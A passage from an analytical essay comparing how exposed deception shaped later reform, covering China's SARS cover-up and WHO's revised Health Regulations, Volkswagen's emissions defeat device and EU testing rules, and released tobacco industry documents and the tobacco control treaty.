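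If a government has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event of this kind, Article 7 requires it to give WHO all relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin. The requirement applies even if the government suspects a laboratory accident, for example.

Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. It must assess them and try to verify them with the government concerned before acting. It normally tells member states where a report came from, but it may keep the source confidential when there is good reason, which could matter a great deal to a doctor in Jiang's position.

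Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to make an initial reply to a request for verification. If the government then refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO may share what it knows with other governments, provided the risk is large enough to justify this.

Article 12 lets WHO's director-general decide whether an event is an international emergency. The director-general must consult the government and an expert committee but doesn't need the government's consent.

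If these rules had applied in February 2003, China would have had to give an initial reply to WHO's inquiry of 10 February by the next day. Guangdong's officials went public on 11 February, and officials in Guangzhou falsely claimed that the outbreak was under control. A government can therefore meet a deadline with a false answer. WHO's ability to compare the answer with other reports is a stronger protection than the deadline.

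### What the exposure added

The idea of using unofficial reports predates SARS. In 1995, participants at a WHO consultation on revising the Regulations concluded that "in this age of wide media coverage, nothing can be hidden". WHO set up a formal network for outbreak alerts in 2000 and relied on a search engine that scanned the Internet. In the roughly four years to March 2002, its alert system examined 538 cases in 132 countries. The World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, approved the use of unofficial sources in 2001.

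Margesson and Salaam conclude that SARS "added momentum" to a revision that was already well under way. They cite WHO documents from December 2002 and January 2003 for the plan to finish it in 2005. Those documents predate Jiang's statement, so the exposure doesn't seem to have brought the date forward. It may have prevented further delay, since the revision had already taken years.

The epidemic would have put pressure on governments even without a cover-up. *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* (deLisle, 2004) reports that SARS had killed 812 people and infected more than 8,400 by July 2003. Tuberculosis was killing over 100,000 people a year in China alone, but SARS caused more alarm because it was new and could travel by air to any large city within a day. The outbreak in Toronto killed more than 30 people and cost Canada tens of millions of dollars a day. If China had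 been honest, SARS would still have been missing from the list, so Article 6 probably resulted more from the epidemic and the earlier plans than from the lies.

The epidemic might also have been smaller if China had been honest. Vietnam asked for international help immediately and was the first country to contain SARS, with 63 cases and five deaths. It was also lucky, because the disease arrived with a single traveller who had spent less than three days among the public before entering hospital. If China's secrecy let SARS spread further, the cover-up indirectly caused some of the alarm about the disease.

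Articles 9 and 10 respond more directly to concealment, although plans for them existed too. The exposure probably helped mainly by weakening the objection that WHO had no business questioning a government about events on its own territory. Fidler argues that information from doctors, emails and the Internet repeatedly forced China to retreat, although China was acting within the law. Member states had thus seen unofficial reports work when official ones were false. Defending a government's right to do what China had just done would also have been awkward. This account of the exposure's effect is inferred from the order of events, and records of the negotiations would be better evidence.

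The Assembly first responded in May 2003, a month after the dismissals in Beijing, by adopting two resolutions. Margesson and Salaam dispute some newspapers' claim that these gave WHO wider powers. The resolution on SARS made eleven non-binding recommendations to member states. The other, an interim measure until the new Regulations were ready, emphasised cooperation but gave WHO little new authority to intervene and no power to reprimand a government. Even so, the American delegation at first asked for a postponement and dropped the request only when it found no support.

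### Reforms inside China

On 12 May 2003 China issued rules on public health emergencies that required officials to report them promptly and truthfully, but gave the public no matching right to information. On the same day a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, an analysis by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), concludes that the reforms were meant to get information to Beijing without loosening control of the press. In June, for example, the authorities blocked an issue of the magazine Caijing that discussed the government's handling of SARS.

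China also spent heavily on disease control and built an online system for hospitals to report cases directly to the national disease control centre. In spring 2019 the centre's director, George Gao, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. On 30 December he learned of a new outbreak in Wuhan from social media (Yang, 2026, *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*). City and provincial officials had tried to manage the outbreak locally, and doctors who circulated warnings faced investigation or punishment.

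In 2004, Huang had warned of such a repeat. Local officials still answered to their superiors and not to the public, and the campaign against SARS had made them personally responsible for cases in their area, which gave officials who feared for their jobs another reason to lie. Punishing cover-ups should discourage them, but officials may be more likely to hide an outbreak if they are punished for having one at all.

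Two Chinese laws of 2025 address some of these failures. The revised law on infectious diseases protects whistleblowers and generally allows the strictest measures against a new disease before its cause is known. A new law on health emergencies grants immunity to people who report them. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first person to report a major outbreak. Yang thinks the reforms have strengthened the system but that politics still limits them. Protection for reporting through approved channels might not cover someone who, like Jiang, gave the figures to a foreign magazine.

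### COVID-19 and the limits of the new powers

The 2005 Regulations don't allow WHO to send inspectors into a country without its consent, and they set no penalty for hiding an outbreak. COVID-19 showed how much these limits matter, although WHO got information much faster than in 2003. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. WHO asked China for information the next day, without having to wait for a formal notification, and received some on 3 January.

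The bigger problem was that the replies gave WHO limited information. Yang writes that by the turn of the year, Chinese authorities had several genetic sequences of the virus and enough evidence to close the market they suspected was its source. But they gave too little weight to the possibility that the disease was spreading between people. WHO's director-general did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. Yang attributes WHO's caution partly to its limited access to information. Article 12 lets the director-general overrule a government, but he may still depend on that government for information.

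Critics accuse China of withholding what it knew, which its government denies. Yang finds both deliberate suppression of warnings and honest misjudgement of the evidence, so his account supports neither side completely. Whether China broke Articles 6 and 7 depends on what its officials knew on particular days, and WHO has no power to make them hand over their records. Other countries provided a partial check on China's reporting when Thailand and Japan detected infected travellers in mid-January, much as Swedish experts had detected the fallout from Chernobyl.

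### The 2024 amendments and the pandemic agreement

WHO's members amended the Regulations in 2024, after the pandemic had shown their limits. The amendments add a category of "pandemic emergency" and provisions on solidarity and equity between countries, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). Neither addition would make it much harder for a country to hide an outbreak.

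The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Its health secretary and secretary of state said the amendments threatened American sovereignty, but also did too little to protect WHO from political influence and censorship, especially by China. It is hard to address both complaints, because WHO would need more power over governments in general to resist a secretive one.

The updated rules took effect in September 2025 for states that hadn't rejected them. Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter critical of WHO, counts twelve states that rejected them, including the United States and Argentina, which have both since left the organisation.

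The amendments also created a committee of member states to help put the Regulations into practice. Its first meeting is due to open on 31 August 2026. Its draft terms rely on collaboration and learning from other members, and the main list of its purposes does not mention penalties. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, argue that this draft would weaken member states' supervision of the rules.

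The Assembly adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it isn't yet in force. States can't sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). They missed the original May 2026 deadline and, after further talks that November, now aim to finish by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports.

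Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data and have fair access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. Governments have often hidden outbreaks because reporting them brought only losses. A country that expected vaccines in return for its samples would have at least one material reason to report, although this might not outweigh the immediate harm from closed borders and lost trade.

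## How Volkswagen's deception changed emissions testing and enforcement

In September 2015 the German carmaker Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests. It later said that 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The SARS outbreak in Beijing had been kept secret, but European regulators had known since at least 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They didn't know that one manufacturer had arranged this on purpose. We can therefore compare how governments responded to the same pollution before and after they had proof of the deceit.

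### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), including the harmful gas nitrogen dioxide. In an official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public, so carmakers can write software that recognises it.

The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which includes a statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to, describes how the company cheated on emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where much stricter NOx limits were about to take effect. Their supervisors realised that they couldn't design a car that met the limits and that enough Americans would buy. The engineers therefore wrote software, known in American law as a defeat device, that kept emissions low when the driving matched the test pattern and weakened the emissions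 controls the rest of the time. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

Some engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned that similar software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, served only to beat the test and must not go into the American cars. In November, a supervisor heard the objections and told the team to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

By 2012 parts were failing in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the cheating software better at recognizing tests by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance in cars it had already sold, and told customers that the update would improve their cars.

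Audi cheated differently with its larger engines. On the road, these engines used less AdBlue, a urea solution that reduces NOx, so the cars needed only a small tank and had more room for luggage.

### From a road test to an admission

In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned of a study by West Virginia University for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The researchers had measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. As with the Swedish radiation readings after Chernobyl, outsiders could measure what the people responsible were hiding.

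The California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen to explain the difference and ran more tests. Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014, staff presented the fines the company could face if regulators found the device, the kind of calculation for which mock jurors punish companies. In October, employees told the board that driving patterns and technical problems explained the results.

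After these answers, the regulators kept testing and asked increasingly specific questions. They also threatened to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next meeting that still concealed the device. The next day, an employee disobeyed and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the cheating on 3 September but falsely implied that he had only just found out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, announced the violation on 18 September.

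Volkswagen itself admitted the deception, but 18 months after the road test and under a threat to its sales, so the case is much closer to exposure than to voluntary disclosure.

### When a known gap became a fraud

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, had already begun to address the gap between laboratory and road emissions. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the Commission's research centre reported a large discrepancy in NOx emissions in 2011. A working group began looking for a better test that year, and in October 2012 it chose to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. Agence Europe's *Green light for RDE* (2015) records that a committee of national experts agreed on the procedure on 19 May 2015, four months before the scandal.

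Dirty air in cities was a reason to act even without the fraud. According to a background note in the files of the Bundestag, the German parliament, 22 EU member states faced legal action from the European Commission over nitrogen dioxide, as well as lawsuits from their own citizens.

After September 2015, governments also began to check manufacturers' claims. Authorities in eight countries retested diesel cars and found that nearly all recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, some emitting more than ten times the limit. Almost every carmaker then organised recalls. The European Parliament opened an inquiry, which found that national authorities did only the minimum checks and that most tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories.

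Before the scandal, officials could blame the gap between test results and emissions on the road on an outdated test. Carmakers could also exploit known loopholes, for example by adjusting the brakes before a test. A more realistic test would deal with both problems, but proof that a company had lied seems to have mattered mainly because it made it necessary to ask who was checking the companies and the authorities that approved their cars.

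The comparison is imperfect because the scandal also drew much more publicity than a technical report from a research centre. If high emissions without any cheating had been as widely publicised, they might have led to some of the same retests and recalls.

### American penalties under existing law

The United States already banned defeat devices, so prosecutors didn't need a new law. In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import goods. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to accept an independent monitor for up to three years. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000.

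Volkswagen had separately reached a $15 billion settlement with environmental authorities and car owners, according to the Associated Press's *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). In its civil settlements, it agreed to take most of its diesel cars off the market or modify them, pay $2.9 billion into a fund for reducing NOx, and invest $2 billion in charging and promoting electric cars. By then prosecutors had also charged seven employees.

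The plea agreement shows roughly how much concealment can increase a corporate fine under American law. Prosecutors started from a loss of $8.5 billion and gave Volkswagen a "culpability score" of 11, including three points for obstruction. A score that high at least doubles the starting figure, so the minimum fine was $17.1 billion. If Volkswagen had promptly reported itself before any investigation, it would have avoided the obstruction points and received a five-point deduction instead of two under the sentencing guidelines. That would have lowered its score to 5 and halved the minimum fine to $8.5 billion. Prosecutors took about 20% off the $17.1 billion minimum because the company had cooperated, then subtracted $11 billion that it was already paying in civil settlements.

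This calculation understates the benefit of an early confession, because a company that confessed soon after its first sales would also have sold far fewer illegal cars and caused a smaller loss. It also doesn't measure the political response. The guidelines existed before the scandal, so the higher fine reflects how the law treats dishonest companies in general rather than how angry Americans were at Volkswagen.

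The American response reached the third grade on the five-grade scale, lawsuits and penalties. It was exceptionally costly for a response of that kind, but it mostly applied existing rules to one company.

### What Europe changed

European governments punished Volkswagen less but changed more rules. By February 2019 no EU member state had fined a manufacturer for breaking the rules on type approval, the certification a new model needs before it goes on sale. Some governments used other laws. The German state of Lower Saxony secured €1 billion from Volkswagen this way, and Bavaria secured €800 million from Audi. The highest fine that Dutch consumer law allowed was €450,000. The European Commission took legal action against seven governments that had no system of penalties or hadn't penalised Volkswagen.

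The Court of Auditors' general verdict is that the scandal "accelerated many legislative changes". The effect differed between measures:

| Measure | Before the scandal | Afterwards | Likely effect of the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test with more realistic driving | Work began in 2007 | Adopted in June 2017 | Little; it predated the scandal |
| On-road NOx test | Experts agreed the procedure in May 2015 | Binding for new models from September 2017 | Predated it; the decision on limits may have come sooner |
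| Duty to declare how emissions controls change with conditions | No such duty | In force from May 2016 | Probably caused by it |
| Type-approval regulation | No specific EU oversight of national authorities | Adopted in 2018, fully applicable from September 2020 | Speeded, and probably made stricter |
| Collective redress for consumers | Only a recommendation to governments | Proposed in April 2018, law in 2020 | Speeded, perhaps caused |

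The 2018 regulation is the most direct response to the deceit. It lets the Commission test cars, order recalls, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, unless national authorities have already fined them. CLEPA's *European Commission on RDE agreement* reproduces the text in which the Commission announced a revision of the type-approval rules in October 2015, within six weeks of the EPA's statement.

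The regulation also requires authorities to test cars that are already on the road. A manufacturer can prepare a prototype for its approval test, but it can't easily prepare a car that somebody else has been driving for two years. Recognised independent groups may also run tests, much as the West Virginia researchers did. But the minimum number of official tests is low. The Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands might have to check the exhaust emissions of only three cars a year. The Commission's own plan to test 40 to 50 models a year may matter more.

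The duty to declare emissions strategies helps prevent hidden software mainly when somebody tests whether the declarations are true. The United States already had a similar duty, but Volkswagen evaded it by lying.

Collective redress lets consumers with the same complaint sue together. American owners received compensation through a joint lawsuit, but in 2018 only five EU countries had a fully working procedure for such lawsuits, according to a consumer organisation's study. The Commission presented its proposal as a response to this difference, although it came too late to help Volkswagen's European customers.

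### Looser limits within six weeks

The exposure does not seem to have greatly strengthened governments' resolve, even in October 2015, when the effect should have been clearest. National experts were then deciding how much NOx a car could emit in the new on-road test. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the Commission had first proposed allowing 128 on the road. On 28 October, 40 days after the EPA's announcement, the experts agreed on 168, or 2.1 times the laboratory limit. According to DieselNet's *EU's TCMV votes to adopt key elements to Real Driving Emissions test*, they also agreed to lower the on-road limit to 1.5 times the laboratory limit for new models from January 2020 and for all new cars a year later.

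The stated aim was to give manufacturers time to adapt. DW, a German broadcaster, called the compromise "industry-friendly". In a European Parliament (2016) debate the following January, the Commission said it had wanted stricter limits but couldn't persuade the member states. Reports differ on whether Germany, Volkswagen's home country, supported the Commission's proposal. In Agence Europe's *Member states have week to agree on 2nd RDE package*, the commissioner responsible counted it among the supporters, but other press reports from the same month listed it among the opponents.

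Agence Europe also reported that the procedure agreed in May was due to become binding in September 2017, so the scandal doesn't seem to have brought that date forward either.

These limits were looser than the Commission's proposal but much tighter than cars' actual emissions. Diesels that met the two most recent laboratory standards emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams per kilometre on the road. The agreement therefore suggests that the exposure did not have a strong effect, but it does not show that governments did nothing. Governments may have found it hard to oppose on-road testing in public that autumn, and much easier to bargain over a multiplier in a committee of experts.

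Public anger had not stopped the Commission from relaxing the limits, but in December 2018 a court ruled that it had no power to do so in this way, according to a summary of a parliamentary resolution on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Commission told the European Parliament (2019) that Parliament and the member states would now set the on-road multipliers together.

The on-road test, which officials had started planning before anybody exposed the fraud, was probably the most effective reform. It seems to have reduced pollution more than the measures aimed at existing cars. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the 168-milligram standard. Volkswagen recalled over 8 million cars in the EU, mostly for new software, but motoring clubs that tested nine recalled vehicles from various brands found that their NOx emissions had fallen by an average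 of only 25%. But new cars still had problems. *Three years after Dieselgate* (Magdalinski, 2018) cites a study by the campaign group Transport & Environment that found many new diesels emitting far more on the road than EU limits allowed.

### Deaths, and suspicion of other carmakers

In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (2015), Barrett and colleagues estimated that excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated about 1,200 early deaths across Europe from cars Volkswagen sold in Germany alone. Both figures are uncertain because they come from models that combine emissions, weather and the health effects of pollution.

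Volkswagen paid the most in the United States, although its cars did much more harm in Europe. If the size of the damage had determined the penalties, European governments would have imposed the heavier ones. The United States had clearer rules, larger fines and a procedure that let owners sue together.

Bachmann and colleagues found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal also reduced American sales of other German cars, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They attribute this mainly to damage to the shared reputation of German carmakers. Customers apparently treated one company's fraud as evidence about similar companies, just as the outsiders in the earlier example suspected every AI developer after one exposure. The later retests partly justified suspicion of the wider industry, because many brands' cars polluted heavily on the road, although this didn't prove that those brands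 had cheated in the same way.

### Trials and claims in 2025 and 2026

German courts are still deciding who was responsible. cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that the first large fraud trial ended in May 2025 with prison sentences for two defendants and suspended sentences for two others. All four see themselves as scapegoats and appealed. Cases against 31 more people were then open. One went to trial in November 2025, and a third trial, with five defendants, had begun by March 2026. On 5 November 2026, Brahmann (2026) reported in *VW-Dieselskandal* that a new attempt at a fraud trial was under way and that responsibility remained unresolved.

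Martin Winterkorn, who resigned as Volkswagen's chief executive days after the exposure, denies any criminal responsibility. The court has provisionally halted his trial because of his health. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. Volkswagen attributed about €300 million of damage to him but had agreed to settle its claim against him for €4.1 million. In October 2026 a court invalidated the shareholders' approval of that settlement, according to MOZ's *Dieselskandal* (2026).

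In England, more than 1.6 million people joined claims against several carmakers over diesel emissions. The King's Bench Division's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) lists Volkswagen among the defendants in the wider litigation, but Volkswagen wasn't one of the five companies whose cars the court examined as test cases. On 10 July 2026 the judge defined a defeat device narrowly. According to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), software qualifies only if it detects an official test and its purpose is to make the emissions controls work better during the test than on the road.

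By that definition, only three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot or Citroën models, had illegal devices, according to the law firm Leigh Day (2026). The judge dismissed almost all the other allegations. Leigh Day argues that the law in Great Britain now differs significantly from that in much of Europe. Under the ruling, a device is illegal only if it recognises the test, so high emissions on the road aren't enough to prove that a car had one. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the few findings against them.

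## How released tobacco industry documents fed a global treaty

Almost everybody knew that smoking was dangerous before the tobacco companies' internal documents came out, just as European regulators knew about diesel pollution before Volkswagen's fraud was exposed. British doctors had published a major report on smoking and health in 1962. The documents added proof of what the companies had known and how they had planned to stop governments from acting. In 2003 WHO's members adopted a treaty on tobacco, and one of its articles requires governments to protect their policies from the industry. The documents probably had much more influence on that article than on the decision to create a treaty.

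### From a leak to a public archive

In 1994 several thousand pages of internal papers leaked from Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker owned by British American Tobacco (BAT). Merrell Williams, a paralegal for the company's lawyers, had secretly copied them. Researchers published the first studies of the papers in 1995.

The state of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, got far more by suing the major tobacco companies. The companies had to hand over millions of pages in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's records. A company that settles a lawsuit can often keep such papers private. But *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* recounts that the state's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, insisted on their release when this case ended in 1998. The companies had to open the papers to the public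 for ten years in two depositories, one in Minnesota and one in Guildford, England.

Later that year, 46 other states jointly settled with the industry in the Master Settlement Agreement. It required the companies to post their documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. A federal racketeering judgment later also required them to publish documents. By 2016 the online archive held over 14 million documents, according to *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*.

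The archive is incomplete. Japan Tobacco wasn't part of the Master Settlement Agreement, and the other companies still withhold some papers as trade secrets or confidential legal advice. Tobacco companies also have a history of destroying documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* (2008) warns that research based on the archive probably understates what they did.

### What the companies knew

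*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) reports that the released documents showed tobacco companies had known for decades that their products caused cancer and were addictive. The companies denied both while designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. They put lawyers in charge of some research so that they could hide the results, and they paid leading academics to study other causes of cancer and heart disease, which drew attention away from smoking. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug.

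Some documents are less damning. In 1994 Philip Morris told an American advisory committee that addictiveness was largely a matter of opinion and that smoking couldn't be addictive because it doesn't intoxicate. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* compares such statements with the company's internal papers. An internal slide deck from 1995 lists nicotine as only one of several reasons people smoke, alongside psychological and social ones. Some of the company's scientists may therefore have believed part of what it said in public. Quoting only the worst memos makes the industry's private opinions look more uniform than they were.

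### Why the documents remained useful

Most scandals fade when reporters move on, but campaigners could still quote the tobacco documents years later. It is harder for an executive to dispute a plan his own company wrote than a journalist's account of his motives.

The documents also discredited the companies as partners. British governments had long relied on voluntary agreements with the industry. The first, in 1972, put "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as advice to leave a long stub. A 1989 planning document prepared for a large British tobacco company showed that companies knew such agreements were ineffective. According to Gilmore and colleagues, the companies promoted the agreements to avoid binding rules and gain credibility with governments. The companies' programmes against teenage smoking had the same purpose.

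A minister who reads that cigarette manufacturers used earlier cooperation to prevent regulation will find it harder to think they can help design a sensible warning label. Medical evidence can't discredit them as partners in this way, because a minister who knows that cigarettes kill may still think their manufacturers can help. But the documents can't explain the whole change in Britain. Binding rules had begun to replace voluntary agreements there in 1991, three years before the leak, when a European directive made warning labels compulsory.

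Researchers could also search the archive again to answer new questions. The lawyers in Minnesota had wanted evidence about smoking and health. In *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*, Lee and Collin used BAT's papers to study cigarette smuggling into China, and found large differences between the imports companies reported and the sales in BAT's records. For *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations*, another team searched for the names of pesticides and officials and narrowed nearly 300,000 results to about 2,000 useful documents. A newspaper exposé can't support this kind of work, because readers see only the pages the journalist chose.

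### WHO searches the archive

In summer 1999 an internal WHO report suggested that tobacco companies had tried to obstruct the agency's work. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's director-general, asked four independent experts to search the released industry documents. Thomas Zeltner of Switzerland led the committee, and David Kessler, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, was a member.

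WHO's report *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) describes a long and mostly hidden campaign. In November 1988 senior Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and planned how to counter 26 threats to the industry, the first of which was WHO's tobacco programme. Tobacco companies also paid some of WHO's consultants, staged events to distract journalists from its conferences and lobbied other United Nations agencies to oppose it. They spent millions of dollars trying to halt or influence a study of passive smoking by WHO's cancer research agency.

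Much of the campaign depended on people who seemed independent. The companies tried to convince developing countries that tobacco control was a concern of rich countries and would ruin their farmers. One document proposed using an association of tobacco growers as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO".

The documents are better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved. The committee concluded that some tactics had worked and some had not, and it couldn't tell whether others had. It said it was reasonable to believe that the campaign had done significant harm, but it didn't estimate the number of resulting deaths. The Boca Raton plan seems to have lasted only a year, although parts of it continued well into the 1990s. Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* reported that Philip Morris admitted the meeting had taken place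 but denied that its purpose was to undermine WHO.

The committee made 58 recommendations. By April 2001 WHO had begun requiring experts, consultants and advisers to declare their interests before it appointed them, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001). The committee also wanted member states to discuss whether their delegates had ties to tobacco companies, and it proposed a publicity campaign for the planned tobacco treaty.

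WHO kept talking to the industry, however. In October 2000, only months after the report, it invited selected companies to tell one of its scientific committees how they were trying to reduce the harm from their products.

### Article 5.3 and its guidelines

Governments began negotiating the treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, that same month. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", but only "in accordance with national law", which leaves them some freedom. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, calls the article one of the treaty's unique features because it denies a whole industry any direct say in how the treaty is run.

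In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines on applying Article 5.3. The guidelines start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Gilmore and colleagues attribute this phrase to the article itself, but its wording is much milder. The guidelines aren't binding, although Burci considers them an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

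Several of the recommendations closely match tactics that the documents had revealed:

| Tactic in the documents | Recommendation in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Using voluntary agreements to avoid binding rules | Reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements with the industry |
| Secretly paying consultants and advisers | Prevent conflicts of interest among officials, and keep industry employees off bodies that set health policy |
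| Lobbying officials through apparently independent groups | Meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and do so openly |
| Running youth programmes to fight regulation | Don't treat the industry's "socially responsible" activities as a public service |

The documents had a traceable effect on what the treaty's members agreed to do. In 2001 WHO's World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on the industry's interference that cited the expert committee's findings, and the guidelines quote this resolution in their opening paragraph. A match of this kind could otherwise be a coincidence, since governments might distrust an industry's lobbyists without having read its files.

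The American lawsuits more directly influenced Article 19 of the treaty, on legal liability. According to Burci, the article grew out of the lawsuits' success. Its supporters had hoped to make tobacco companies liable internationally, but negotiators couldn't find a workable way to do this. Under the final text, governments are mainly asked to share information and help one another with legal cases.

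### Whether there would have been a treaty anyway

Gilmore and colleagues also claim that the documents helped to start the negotiations, which they date to 1996, but the order of events makes this doubtful. Roemer, Taylor and Lariviere (2005), in *Origins of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control*, trace the treaty to 1993, when Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor decided to apply to tobacco Taylor's idea that WHO should start using its power to make treaties. They proposed options to WHO in 1995. Some WHO officials resisted at first, but the Health Assembly voted in 1996 to develop a convention. Roemer and Taylor were describing their own achievement, so they may have overstated its importance, but the date of the vote isn't in dispute.

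The idea thus predates the Brown & Williamson leak. The leaked papers could have influenced some governments in the 1996 vote, but the far larger release came with the Minnesota settlement in 1998, too late to affect it.

The later documents had more opportunity to influence what followed the 1996 vote. That vote didn't start negotiations, as Gilmore and colleagues imply. The Assembly launched them only in 1999 and 2000, after the archives had opened, so the documents may have helped to turn a resolution into talks. But there were other causes in the same years. Burci emphasises Brundtland's leadership and a 1999 World Bank report, which found that governments could reduce smoking while raising more revenue. He also points to the spread of multinational tobacco companies into developing countries as trade became freer, a problem that no government could solve alone.

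*The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* (Reubi and Berridge, 2016) traces international efforts to control tobacco even further back, to contacts between cancer researchers in the 1950s. Most of the treaty deals with measures such as higher taxes, warning labels, limits on advertising and bans on smoking in public places. The danger of smoking would justify these measures even if the companies had been honest about it. The exposure of the documents probably strengthened an existing plan, as with the 2005 Health Regulations, which WHO was already revising before SARS. Without the documents, there would probably still have been a tobacco treaty, but it seems less likely that it would have treated the industry as an opponent.

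### The campaign against the treaty

Public exposure didn't stop the companies from trying to weaken the treaty. Because they had to keep adding documents to the archive, researchers could later read about that campaign too. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 4,500 documents and found 1,366 relevant to the campaign.

The companies repeated several arguments from the 1980s, including the claim that tobacco control served rich countries at the expense of poor ones. The growers' association, which the companies had founded, again warned that farmers would suffer. BAT continued to question WHO's authority to negotiate the treaty, even though two legal analyses it had commissioned accepted that authority. The companies also paid for legal opinions on whether the treaty would violate trade agreements. Most of these opinions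 remain secret as confidential legal advice, so the archive obtained through the courts is least complete on the companies' legal work.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved. Negotiators had agreed on almost nothing after four of their six sessions, but Burci blames this mainly on inexperienced health officials and rigid regional groups. The negotiators later gave up on a total ban on tobacco advertising, largely to satisfy a few important governments, which may have been responding to the industry or to their own economic interests.

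### The United States and the weak points of Article 5.3

Most of the documents came from American lawsuits, but the United States has signed the treaty without ratifying it. According to the Washingtonian, an adviser to the American health secretary telephoned the country's negotiator in Geneva, Thomas Novotny, in May 2001 and ordered him to abandon positions that the United States had taken under President Clinton. The final text also prohibits reservations, which let a country opt out of particular provisions. American officials had argued that they would struggle to get legislators to approve a treaty with such a ban.

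Although the industry's deceit was best documented in the United States, an American bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco gave the industry a place on an advisory committee. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) points out that this conflicts with Article 5.3 of the treaty, which doesn't bind the United States. American courts and state governments had made the industry pay and publish its files, but no settlement could commit the president and the Senate to ratifying a treaty.

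Elsewhere the treaty spread quickly, taking effect in February 2005 and reaching 181 parties by January 2020. But it doesn't require governments to submit disputes to arbitration, and by 2020 none had volunteered to. Gilmore and colleagues find that officials outside health ministries often know little about Article 5.3, and that companies increasingly work through third parties. The industry can also now cite newer products such as e-cigarettes as a reason to take part in health policy.

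In New Zealand, a party to the treaty, members of parliament from the governing coalition regularly repeated the industry's arguments when defending a repeal of tobacco controls. *Looking back and planning ahead* (2025) leaves open whether they did so deliberately. Article 5.3 makes it easier to object when a company's lobbyist attends a policy meeting, but it helps much less against a politician who makes the lobbyist's case without any publicly visible contact.

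## Why TEPCO's exposed falsification did not bring reform before Fukushima

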